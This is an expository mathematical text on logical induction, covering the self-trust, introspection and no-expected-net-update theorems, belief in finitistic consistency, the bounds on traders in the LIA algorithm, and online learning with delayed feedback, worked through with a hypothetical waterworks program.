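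- if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ lies between $a_n+\delta_n$ and $b_n-\delta_n$, the market's price for "$a_n<P_n(\varphi_n)<b_n$" is above $1-\varepsilon_n$;
- if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is at most $a_n-\delta_n$ or at least $b_n+\delta_n$, the market's price for that sentence is below $\varepsilon_n$.

With bounds of 0.70 and 0.80 and a margin of 0.01, a market that prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.75 should assign probability near 1 to the statement that this price is between the bounds. If it prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.705, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the price is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

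The theorem does not bound the market's error at any fixed stage, despite the words "for every $n$". In the first case, the proof defines $\varepsilon_n$ as the market's shortfall from certainty on day $n$ plus $1/n$. If the market on day 400 gave a price of only 0.2 to a true sentence about its own prices, $\varepsilon_{400}$ would be 0.8025 and the theorem would still hold.

A version of introspection for expected values gives $E_n(X_n)\approx_n E_n(\text{“}E_n(X_n)\text{”})$. On day $f(n)$, then, the market gives nearly the same expected value to $X_n$ and to its own current expectation of $X_n$. The other result, *preemptive learning*, carries this agreement back to day $n$. For sentences, it reads

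$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P_n(\varphi_n)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{m\ge n}P_m(\varphi_n).$$

Here the supremum is the highest price that $\varphi_n$ will reach on or after day $n$. If that price is at least 0.9 for all large $n$, then the price on day $n$ must eventually stay above any given level below 0.9. A matching result holds for low prices, and both extend to differences between expected values. Since the gap between $X_n$ and the forecast will be close to zero on day $f(n)$, it must already be close to zero on day $n$.

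The result for probabilities follows by turning sentences into variables. The *indicator* $\mathbb 1(\varphi)$ has the value 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false, and its expected value approaches the price of $\varphi$. This gives the theorem called *no expected net update*:

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\approx_n E_n(\text{“}P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\text{”}).$$

This property is the counterpart of the classical identity $P_0(H)=E_0[P_1(H)]$. A logical inductor cannot keep assigning probability 0.60 to the nth flood sentence forever while expecting to assign it 0.70 later.

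### Agreement on average is not trust

A program can satisfy this identity and still expect its later beliefs to be worthless. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose the program assigns $\varphi$ probability 0.5 today. It is sure that by the later day it will have computed whether $\varphi$ is true, and that it will then assign $\varphi$ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as today's.

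The *conditional* form of no expected net update rules this out in the long run. It adds a stake $w$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the market's own prices on the later day:

$$E_n(\text{“}X_n\cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”})\approx_n E_n(\text{“}E_{f(n)}(X_n)\cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”}).$$

An efficient program must be able to write down the formula for the stake, and the stake must vary continuously with the prices. If the stake is always 1, the equation reduces to expected future expectations. In the perverse example, let $X$ be the indicator of $\varphi$ and let the stake be the later price. The left side is 0, because the later price is 0 whenever $\varphi$ is true. The right side is 0.5, because half of the time the later price is 1, and so is its square. A logical inductor cannot keep this gap forever.

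The proof again starts on day $f(n)$, when that day's market prices are available and the stake is therefore a known number. The introspection result still holds after both sides are multiplied by the stake. Preemptive learning then extends the equation back to day $n$.

The same stake shows that the predecessor expects its later prices to be more accurate. Let $Y$ be the later price of $\varphi_n$. The conditional theorem gives $E_n(\mathbb 1(\varphi_n)\,Y)\approx_n E_n(Y^2)$. The later squared error is $(\mathbb 1(\varphi_n)-Y)^2$, and expanding it gives an expected value today of about $P_n(\varphi_n)-E_n(Y^2)$. With the figures from the spare-tank trial, where the later price is 0.90 with probability 0.60 and 0.40 with probability 0.40, $E_n(Y^2)$ is 0.55 and the expected error is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. That matches the classical calculation, in which today's expected error was 0.21. In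 general $E_n(Y^2)$ is at least about $P_n(\varphi_n)^2$, so in the limit the market never expects to become less accurate. (This calculation is a consequence of the conditional theorem, not part of its statement.)

The *self-trust theorem* applies the conditional form to cases where the market will later be confident. It uses a gradual version of the condition "x exceeds p":

$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x>p)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le p\\ (x-p)/\delta & p<x\le p+\delta\\ 1 & x>p+\delta.\end{cases}$$

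With $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.02$, a later price of 0.95 gets weight 0, a later price of 0.96 gets weight 0.5, and any price above 0.97 gets weight 1. Write $w_n$ for $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)$, the weight that the later price of $\varphi_n$ will receive. The theorem is

$$E_n(\text{“}\mathbb 1(\varphi_n)\cdot w_n\text{”})\gtrsim_n p_n\cdot E_n(\text{“}w_n\text{”}).$$

The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side may exceed the right by any amount, but any shortfall tends to zero. The term $E_n(\text{“}w_n\text{”})$ on the right is roughly today's probability that the later price will exceed $p_n$. The left side is roughly today's probability that this happens and $\varphi_n$ is also true. Dividing the left side by $E_n(\text{“}w_n\text{”})$ gives Garrabrant and colleagues' informal reading, that the current probability of $\varphi$, given that its later probability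 will exceed $p$, is at least about $p$. This holds even if the market's current probability for $\varphi$ is low.

The theorem follows from the conditional form with $w_n$ as the stake. The weight is zero unless the later price exceeds $p_n$, so the later price times the weight is never less than $p_n$ times the weight. The same argument for low prices shows that the current probability, given a later price below $p$, is at most about $p$. In an early draft (August 2016), Garrabrant and colleagues required the widths $\delta_n$ to tend to zero. The full paper drops that condition and lets the thresholds $p_n$ depend on the market's prices.

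This form of self-trust replaces the principle "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", which Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving in general. The new principle uses high confidence in place of proof and high probability in place of truth, and the market only has to satisfy it approximately.

### "My later probability for this sentence is below 0.5"

The theorem is false without the gradual weight. Let $\lambda_n$ be the sentence "on day $f(n)$, the market's price for this sentence is below 0.5". Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building sentences that refer to themselves, guarantees that $\lambda_n$ exists. Similar situations can arise in practice, since a simulated operator might open a bypass valve exactly when the program's price for "the bypass valve opens" is below 0.5.

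Suppose the market could condition on the exact event that the later price of $\lambda_n$ is at least 0.5. Given that event, $\lambda_n$ is false, so its conditional probability should be 0. But self-trust with a sharp threshold would require that probability to be at least 0.5.

We can calculate the size of the failure using another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, *paradox resistance*. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on a given day is below $p$, the market's price for it on that day tends to $p$. The price of $\lambda_n$ on day $f(n)$ is therefore close to 0.5, and its price on day $n$ is also close to 0.5 by no expected net update. On day $n$, the market also assigns about 0.5 to the event that the later price is at least 0.5, since that event is the negation of $\lambda_n$. Sharp self-trust would require a joint probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "$\lambda_n$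 is true and its later price is at least 0.5". But PA refutes that combination, so its price tends to 0.

With a gradual weight the conflict disappears. If $p=0.5$, $\delta=0.01$ and the later price is 0.50001, the weight is only 0.001. In general, the later price is so close to 0.5 that the expected weight tends to zero, so both quantities compared in the theorem are near zero.

Lowering the threshold to 0.49, with a width of 0.005, gives a later price near 0.5 the full weight of 1. The theorem then requires a conditional probability of at least about 0.49 for $\lambda_n$, and the market assigns about 0.5. If the program is given only the fact that the later price will be very near 0.5, it has no efficient way to compute which side of 0.5 the price will fall on.

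Garrabrant and colleagues consider this the right behavior. If the predecessor could read its later price for $\lambda_n$ exactly, it would know whether the sentence was true, which its later self did not know when it set the price. Deferring to the later price would then be a mistake. The theorem shows that deference is justified when the predecessor has only a slightly imprecise view of its later beliefs.

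### The self-trust theorem on day 400

Suppose that on day 400 the program wants to use self-trust for one sentence, $\varphi_{400}$. Let $q$ be its expected weight $E_{400}(\text{“}w_{400}\text{”})$, roughly the probability it gives to "my later price will exceed $p$". Let $e$ be the amount, if any, by which the theorem's left side falls short of its right side on that day. Then

$$E_{400}(\text{“}\mathbb 1(\varphi_{400})\cdot w_{400}\text{”})\ \ge\ pq-e,$$

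and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\text{probability of }\varphi_{400}\text{, given later confidence}\ \ \ge\ \ p-\frac{e}{q}.$$

This bound is a derivation from the theorem, which itself states only that $e$ tends to zero as the day advances. The division by $q$ matters because it magnifies the error when later confidence is unlikely. For $p=0.95$ and $e=0.01$, the bound gives:

| Probability $q$ of later confidence | Lowest conditional probability allowed |
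|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | no restriction |

If the program assigns probability 0.5 to becoming confident by day 800 that the rewrite handles flood 400, an error of 0.01 matters little. The same error matters more when a warning is unlikely. Suppose the program assigns probability 0.01 to becoming confident that "the rewrite breaks the chlorine limit in flood 400". With an error of 0.01, it could plan to ignore that warning entirely without violating the theorem. To keep the sentence's probability, conditional on the program becoming confident of it, at 0.90 or more, the error would have to be at most 0.0005.

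This problem may persist as $n$ grows. Suppose that for each $n$ the program assigns probability $1/n$ to later being confident in $\varphi_n$, and assigns $\varphi_n$ a conditional probability of 0 given that later confidence. The shortfall is $0.95/n$, which tends to zero, so the self-trust theorem alone does not rule out this pattern continuing forever. The theorem can safely be read informally as a statement about conditional probability only when $q$ stays above some fixed positive number or shrinks more slowly than the error.

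The only part of the error $e$ with a known size comes from rounding. On day $n$, the definition of expected value divides the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ steps, so the rounding error for a variable with a known value is at most $1/n$. On day 400, that is 0.0025, which could lower the bound by almost 0.24 when $q$ is 0.01. The rest of the error depends on how much the market has learned, and the theorem gives no figure for it.

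The theorem also covers sequences, not single sentences. The sentence $\varphi_{400}$ is the 400th member of the sequence about floods, but it is also the 400th member of countless other sequences, such as one whose other members are all about prime numbers. The error tends to zero along each sequence, becoming small by a different date in each, but this does not determine the error for $\varphi_{400}$ on day 400. Repeating one sentence forever produces a valid sequence, so the program can apply the theorem to a single claim, such as "the rewrite handles every flood on the list", and learn that its trust in its later price for that claim eventually becomes accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about introspection. Whether the market is right about its own price for a particular sentence on a particular day depends on whether it has yet learned how the two are related. A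 logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on day 400, so the criterion alone cannot bound the error on that day.

### No contradiction within a given length

A logical inductor's trust in its later prices is different from trust in the axioms it reasons from. The waterworks program might consider a successor that acts on proofs in PA, and if PA were inconsistent, that successor could prove any valve setting safe. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor can become confident in a statement without a proof of it.

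Let $\mathrm{Con}(\Gamma)(k)$ be the sentence "there is no proof of a contradiction from the theory $\Gamma$ with $k$ or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if $\Gamma$ is the consistent theory behind the market, then for every computable function $f$,

$$P_n\big(\mathrm{Con}(\Gamma)(\text{“}f(n)\text{”})\big)\approx_n 1.$$

They call this *belief in finitistic consistency*. With $f(n)=2^n$, the sentence for day 400 covers all proofs of up to $2^{400}$ symbols, a number with 121 digits. Nobody could check them all, but the sentence itself is short. If PA is consistent, each such sentence is true and PA can prove it by going through the finitely many possible proofs. The sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, just like the sentences about simulated floods, and a trader could profit from low prices in the same way. (Much shorter proofs may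 exist, and their length matters for agents that rely on proof.)

The argument also applies to other theories. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to expect that ZFC will not produce a contradiction within $f(n)$ symbols. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves PA consistent. An agent that approves successors only by proof has to hand over to successors that use weaker theories, whereas a logical inductor can gain this limited kind of confidence in a stronger theory.

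Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results "unimpressive" by themselves. A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy both, but it could treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. A logical inductor does better because, given an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, its price on day $n$ for "the $n$th theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then.

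Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. If PA is consistent, then so is the theory that adds to PA the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and a successor using that theory would prove at least one falsehood. But consistency is enough for some safety claims. Suppose a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves "the rewrite keeps chlorine under the limit on every simulated flood". If the rewrite failed on some flood, the steps of that simulation could be turned into a proof of the failure in the same theory, which would make the theory inconsistent.

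### Why the general claim stays uncertain

A market can price "no contradiction within $f(n)$ symbols" near 1 on every sufficiently late day $n$, for every computable $f$, without pricing "PA is consistent" near 1. The consistency of PA is a single statement about proofs of every length. If PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that statement, so the theorem-prover never settles it and a trader that buys it at a low price never receives a payout.

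Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, such as "PA is consistent", the sentence's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the price of "PA is consistent" cannot approach 1, suppose that the price of the opposite claim, "PA is inconsistent", fell toward 0. A trader with one dollar could buy one share of that claim once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. Since PA cannot refute the claim, there is always a truth assignment consistent with the theorems released so far under which every share pays a dollar. The trader's highest possible worth would therefore grow without limit, which counts as exploiting the market even though PA is consistent and the shares will never pay.

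Suppose the price of "PA is consistent" settles at 0.9. For any particular length, whether a thousand symbols or $2^{400}$, the market in the limit assigns probability 1 to PA having no proof of a contradiction of at most that length. The remaining 0.1 goes to possibilities in which PA has a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is a *nonstandard number*, larger than every ordinary whole number. The axioms of PA do not rule out such numbers, so no theorem of PA does either.

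A predecessor may need only a limited version of the general claim. If the successor will run for 30 years and write at most a billion symbols a second, it will write fewer than $10^{18}$ symbols, so consistency up to that length is enough to keep it from deriving a contradiction. Here too, though, the theorem does not establish that the waterworks program's price for this limited claim is high on day 400.

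### Beyond a fixed later day

A deferral function always gives a finite day, so the self-trust theorems do not cover the market's limiting prices. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) raised the problem of extending trust to the limit itself. One obstacle is that the proof that prices converge assumes the theory is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. A commenter outlined a construction in which the theorem-prover changes its behavior if it finds a contradiction in PA.

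Other researchers have looked for similar laws in reasoners that do not learn from a market. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies programs that estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, such as the presumption that two quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. The paper contrasts this deductive approach with logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. The self-trust theorems for logical inductors involve a delay of unspecified length because good methods need time to build up a record. An estimator that relies on the arguments themselves might not have to wait for this. Logical induction remains a standard reference point, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

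## How fast trust can arrive

The self-trust theorems give no date by which a logical inductor's trust in its later prices becomes accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove one general result about such dates, which is that no program can predict when the prices of all provable sentences will come near 1. But a predecessor that wants to rely on its own later prices needs such a date only for a much narrower class of sentences. LIA, the algorithm in their paper, also caps each trader's winnings at an explicit number of dollars, which limits how often certain errors can occur.

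### No program can date every theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues used two searches to prove that no computable function $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$ gives, for every theorem $\varphi$, a day after which its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. They had to use ever smaller tolerances $\varepsilon$ because an unprovable sentence could have a limiting price of 0.999, and a search at tolerance 0.05 would never show that it is unprovable.

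A predecessor might settle for that one tolerance, but this does not help, as the following derivation from their theorems shows. Suppose a program $d$ returns a day for every sentence, and whenever PA proves $\varphi$, the price of $\varphi$ stays above 0.95 after day $d(\varphi)$. A second program, the sorter, could then work as follows:

1. Given $\varphi$, it computes $d(\varphi)$ and $d(\neg\varphi)$ and takes the later day.
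2. It computes the prices of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ on each following day until at least one of them is 0.95 or less. This search must end, because the limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
3. It outputs "no" if the price of $\varphi$ is 0.95 or less, and "yes" otherwise.

If PA proves $\varphi$, the price of $\varphi$ never falls that low after the chosen day, so the output is "yes". If PA refutes $\varphi$, it proves $\neg\varphi$, so only a fall in the price of $\varphi$ can have ended the search, and the output is "no".

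By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $\delta$ that PA proves equivalent to "the sorter $d$ outputs 'no' for $\delta$". If $d$ outputs "yes", PA proves that it does and so refutes $\delta$, which means the output should have been "no". If $d$ outputs "no", PA proves that it does and so proves $\delta$, which means the output should have been "yes". Therefore $d$ cannot exist. Given a computable $f$, we could build such a sorter by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, so this also proves the original proposition.

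The longest wait among theorems of at most $L$ symbols therefore grows faster than any computable function of $L$. Faster hardware or a better algorithm cannot change this, because the proof applies to every computable logical inductor.

### Prices about prices

The contradiction requires sentences of every difficulty, including ones that PA neither proves nor refutes. But running the market to day 800, however long that takes, settles the sentence "on day 800, the price of $\varphi_{400}$ exceeds 0.95". A program could sort such sentences into true and false without contradiction, so the proposition does not rule out a computable rate for self-trust.

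It does not supply a computable rate either. For a fixed computable market and a fixed sequence of sentences, a program can compute the self-trust error on each day, and these errors tend to zero. But as Avigad and colleagues noted, a computable sequence can tend to zero without a computable rate of convergence.

The waterworks program can measure the shortfall on day 400 before it decides, even without a rate. Both sides of the self-trust theorem are expectations held on the same day, so the program can calculate each from its current prices for 400 sentences and subtract.

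A large shortfall is a reason for distrust, but a small one is weak evidence of knowledge, because ignorance can also produce it. If no trader active on day 400 trades the relevant sentences, LIA prices them all at 0. Both sides of the inequality are then 0, so the shortfall is 0 even though the market has learned nothing about the floods or itself.

### How LIA limits its traders' winnings

LIA combines three subroutines. The first, *MarketMaker*, receives a day's trading strategy, which specifies how many shares to buy or sell at each possible list of prices. It searches for prices at which the resulting trade can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

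Suppose the strategy is to buy $10\times(0.70-\text{price})$ shares of one sentence, where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.70 it does not trade, so MarketMaker can choose that price. For many sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the strategy buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the strategy buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit.

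The exact list may contain irrational numbers, so MarketMaker tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the trade can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. On day 10 that is less than a tenth of a cent. The gains over all days add up to at most one dollar.

The second subroutine, *Budgeter*, takes a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars. It scales down any order that could push the trader's total loss past $b$ under a truth assignment that the theorem-prover has not yet ruled out. If the trader's possible losses never reach $b$, Budgeter changes nothing.

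*TradingFirm*, the third, takes a list of all efficient traders and runs each one with every whole-dollar budget. It adds up their orders, multiplying those of the $k$th trader with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. The first trader with a budget of 1 dollar gets a weight of 1/4, and the twentieth with the same budget gets about one two-millionth. On day $n$, only the first $n$ traders take part. LIA then sets each day's prices by running MarketMaker against TradingFirm's combined order.

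Garrabrant and colleagues use two lemmas to show that no efficient trader exploits LIA. The constants in those lemmas also give an explicit bound, which their paper does not state. Let $G$ be the net worth of the $k$th trader with budget $b$ under some remaining truth assignment.

- MarketMaker keeps the whole firm's net worth below 1 dollar.
- The other traders can lose no more than their budgets. After weighting, those losses come to at most $\sum_{k'}\sum_{b'}2^{-k'-b'}\,b'=2$ dollars.
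- The firm's net worth is therefore at least $2^{-k-b}G-2$.

Combining these gives

$$2^{-k-b}\,G-2<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G<3\cdot2^{k+b}.$$

This holds on every day and under every remaining truth assignment. It is a fact about LIA alone, so the argument that any single day's prices can be ruined does not affect it.

### Counting the swings in a price

The bound on winnings limits how often a price can swing. A trader can buy one share of a sentence when its price falls below 0.40 and sell it when the price rises above 0.60, completing each purchase by 0.39 and each sale by 0.61 to keep its orders continuous. It gains at least 20 cents each time the price swings from below 0.39 to above 0.61. It never risks a whole dollar, so a budget of $1 doesn't restrict its trades.

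Suppose this trader is twentieth on the list and starts trading on day 20 or later. Its winnings stay below $3\cdot2^{21}=6{,}291{,}456$ dollars, so there can be at most about 31 million swings. Each swing takes at least two days, so 31 million would take at least 170,000 years. This exception bound therefore places no restriction on the first 400 days, when at most 200 swings can occur.

The trader can improve the bound by reinvesting. Suppose it starts with just under a dollar and spends all of its cash at each purchase. Buying at 0.40 and selling at 0.60 multiplies its cash by 1.5, and it still cannot lose more than it started with. After $c$ swings its winnings are roughly $1.5^c-1$ dollars. Since $1.5^{39}$ is about 7.4 million, the price can make at most 38 swings if the reinvesting trader is also twentieth on the list. The table gives both counts for a budget of 1 dollar:

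| Trader's place on the list | Most swings, one share at a time | Most swings, reinvesting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 7 |
| 20 | 31 million | 38 |
| 100 | $3.8\times10^{31}$ | 175 |
| 1,000 | $3.2\times10^{302}$ | 1,713 |

With reinvestment, the number of swings grows in proportion to the trader's place in TradingFirm's list instead of exponentially. But that place can be enormous, because the trader's program has to specify the sentence it trades. If TradingFirm lists programs in order of length, even a 100-bit program could be around place $2^{100}$, which allows about $10^{30}$ swings.

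A different choice of weights removes most of this problem. The factors $2^{-k}$ matter only because they are positive and add up to 1, which is also true of the factors $1/(k(k+1))$. With these new weights, the bound on winnings becomes $3k(k+1)2^b$, which allows about 346 swings when the reinvesting trader is at place $2^{100}$. The number of swings allowed now grows in proportion to the length of the trader's program. The modified algorithm is still a logical inductor, since both lemmas still hold.

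None of these counts limits how long a price can be wrong. A price that stays at 0.30 for a century and then rises to 1 has made only one swing. A trader can't profit from a steadily wrong price until the theorem-prover settles the statement.

### Counting failures of self-trust

The no-expected-net-update theorem compares today's price of $\varphi_n$ with today's forecast of its price on day $f(n)$. Take $f(n)=2n$, and call day $n$ a violation if the forecast is at least 10 cents higher than the price. On such a day, a trader can buy a share of $\varphi_n$ and sell the forecast, then sell the share on day $2n$ at that day's price $v$. When the forecast settles, the trader owes at most $v+1/n$, because the forecast consists of $n$ sentences of the form "the later price exceeds $i/n$". The trader's profit is therefore at least 10 cents minus the rounding error of $1/n$, which is a quarter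 of a cent on day 400. Until the forecast settles, the trader could lose up to 90 cents.

Suppose again that the trader is twentieth on the list with a budget of 1 dollar, and that it opens each position only after the last one has settled. Trading one share at a time, it allows about 63 million violations. If it reinvests, each success multiplies its cash by about 10/9, and it allows about 150. A second trader covers forecasts that are too low. (These counts are sketches. A full proof would also have to deal with the partial orders that continuity requires when the gap is close to 10 cents.)

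The same method works for the self-trust theorem, but the gains are smaller. For a warning with a 1% chance to stay credible, the program needed an error of at most 0.0005. If a trader earns 0.0005 per position, roughly 31,000 successive violations can occur even if it reinvests its gains. Rounding would hide such small errors until after day 2,000.

These numbers count *successive* positions, and each position ties up the trader's money. If the trader opens one on day 400, it cannot open the next before day 800, or the one after that before day 1,600. It could not open the 150th until a day whose number has 48 digits. Every day between openings could be a violation without giving the trader any more profit.

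Settlement takes even longer. The trader can see the price $v$ on day $2n$, but exploitation is defined by the value of its holdings under every truth assignment that the theorem-prover has not ruled out. Until the prover has established what the price was, the trader owes a full dollar under some of those assignments. The direct way to prove the price is to rerun LIA, including its search through price lists, and there are more than $10^{200}$ possible lists for 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent.

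The trader must also detect settlement while running in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a test called "maybe open", which runs the slow check for only $n$ steps on day $n$. The test never marks a position closed too early, but it can keep marking one open long after it has settled.

A trader cannot avoid the delay by opening many positions at once. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a trader spends 1 dollar on each day $n$ on something that it will sell for 2 dollars on day $4n$. By day 400 it has spent 400 dollars and received 200 dollars from its first 100 purchases. On day $n$ it is about $n/2$ dollars in debt. Although every purchase doubles its money, the trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. Their remedy is to have the trader invest only money that earlier positions no longer tie up, so it has to wait again.

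A trader could avoid waiting for settlement by closing both halves of its position on day $2n$ at that day's prices, as the trader does in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of the theorem. This requires the market to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current prices by day $2n$, and the introspection guarantee also gives no date by which that will happen.

If the 150 rounds are the limit, a program can still compute when each position settles, and from that a date by which a violation-free stretch of any requested length must begin. This is another instance of metastability, and the dates are far too late to be of practical use. A predecessor on day 400 also cannot tell whether it is in such a stretch.

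### What prompt feedback makes possible

Published bounds of this kind exist for reasoners that learn each answer right after predicting it. The classic case is Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by combining all programs that might be producing it, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. If the shortest program that produces the sequence is $k$ bits long, then the sum of the prediction errors over all bits is at most

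$$k\ln2+O(1),$$

as *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) recounts. The error on each bit is 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the correct value, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program the total error is at most 693 plus that constant. At most 1,386 bits, plus twice the constant, can therefore receive a probability below 0.5. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ in place of LIA's own, the reinvesting traders gave a similar count, also proportional to the length of a program.

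*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) considers sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern, for example when each even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. Earlier work had concluded that the predictions converge on the patterned bits, but it relied on a proof cited only as private communication and gave no quantitative bounds. The 2026 paper gives upper bounds on the convergence rates. A logical inductor faces a comparable task, since it must find the patterned sentences among many that it cannot predict, but its answers can arrive arbitrarily late.

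Computable methods also do well when feedback comes promptly. In *prediction with expert advice* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi 2006, cited in *Solomonoff induction*, 2026), a program sees forecasts from $N$ experts in each round, makes its own, and then learns the outcome. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best expert. A standard method keeps a weight for each expert, forecasts the weighted average, and multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ after every round.

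Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and averaging forecasts never does worse than averaging their losses. Squared error has this property. The weights start with a total of $N$. After $T$ rounds, the best expert's weight alone is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is its total loss. Meanwhile, a round in which the program loses $\ell$ multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$, by a standard inequality of Hoeffding's. Comparing the two gives

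$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ makes this $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

With $2^{20}$ experts, about a million, and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 263, or 0.026 per round. Over 400 rounds it is at most 53, or 0.13 per round. The waterworks program could use the 400-round bound on day 400 if it learned the result of each simulated flood immediately. The bound limits only the average regret, so the forecast for flood 400 could still be completely wrong.

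*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* compares a logical inductor's strategy to this kind of online learning. One difference is that LIA's experts are traders, who can profit from inconsistent prices without predicting anything. Traders can therefore correct a market's beliefs about its own later prices, even if no individual expert can forecast them.

### When the answers keep arriving later

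A fixed delay multiplies the bound on regret by a known factor. If each result arrives 99 rounds late, the program can run 100 copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before it forecasts again. The bound on total regret is then $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as large, about 2,630 over 10,000 rounds. But if the result for round $n$ arrives only in round $2n$, the program needs about 5,000 copies by round 10,000, and the bound rises to about 18,600. This bound guarantees nothing, because the total loss cannot exceed 10,000.

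Better methods adapt to the delays. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) covers a single agent that faces unbounded delays and knows how late each result is. The agent sets its learning rate based on the results it has received, plus an allowance that grows with the number still outstanding. If the result from round $n$ arrives in round $2n$, half of the results are always outstanding.

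*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that average regret can fail altogether as a measure of performance when delays keep growing. The setting is a simplified model of predicting large computations after watching small ones. In the main example, forecasters predict one fair coin flip once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on. They learn the result of each flip only after making all their forecasts about it.

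The best possible forecast is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per round. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty loses 0 or 1 per round, which is worse on average. After four coins there have been 1,111 forecasts, 1,000 of them about the fourth coin. If that coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111 in total, even if the first three all landed tails. The optimal forecaster has lost about 278, so its regret is at least 0.15 per round. This bound holds again whenever a new coin lands heads, however many coins there have been.

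No other forecaster can avoid this if the pool also contains a gambler who always forecasts tails. A forecaster that gives heads an average probability of 0.5 or less does much worse than the first gambler when the coin lands heads, and one that gives it 0.5 or more does much worse than the second when it lands tails. To keep its average regret near zero, a forecaster would have to favor the correct outcome of every fair coin.

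A similar problem can arise in computation. As simulations grow, a component whose behavior looks random to every available forecaster might appear in more and more of their parts. If thousands of simulated floods depended on the same unresolved pump calculation, a rule that guessed its result could look very accurate or very inaccurate because of that one guess. Giving later forecasts less weight works for this sequence of coins, but it fails if the number of forecasts grows faster, for example to $10^{10^k}$ for the $k$th coin.

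Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on *independent* subsequences, in which each forecast comes after the result of the previous one. This prevents a forecaster from getting credit a thousand times for one lucky guess about a single coin flip. EvOp scores each forecaster against every other and follows the one that does best in its worst comparison. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, and every result there eventually arrives, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

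Discarding the other forecasts makes EvOp slow. In the coin example, the first 1,111,111 forecasts concern only seven coins and so provide about seven comparisons. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor bound the time to convergence for finite pools in which all forecasters keep disagreeing, though they write that calling these bounds "weak" is "an understatement". Let $g$ bound the delays and $h$ the time until forecasters next disagree. To bound the time by which convergence occurs with probability $1-p$, they start from 1 and apply $g$ and then $h$ repeatedly, a number of times proportional to $\log(1/p)$. If each pass multiplies the date by ten, twenty passes give a bound of day $10^{20}$.

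Their theorem also assumes that outcomes are random, whereas a simulated flood has a fixed result. To extend the theorem to fixed results, they would need to define when a fixed sequence looks random to every forecaster with limited computing time, and they knew of no satisfactory definition. They also left open how to match the best forecaster in a pool if none is optimal.

### Smaller pools of traders

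Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how quickly those prices converge, but they leave the size of the trade-off as an open problem. LIA's running time depends on how traders and candidate prices are ordered, which they don't specify, though they call it "abysmal" regardless. The 2026 survey *Math for AI safety* still defines logical inductors only by the condition they satisfy in the limit. It calls for explicit constants in the bounded version of Löb's theorem instead.

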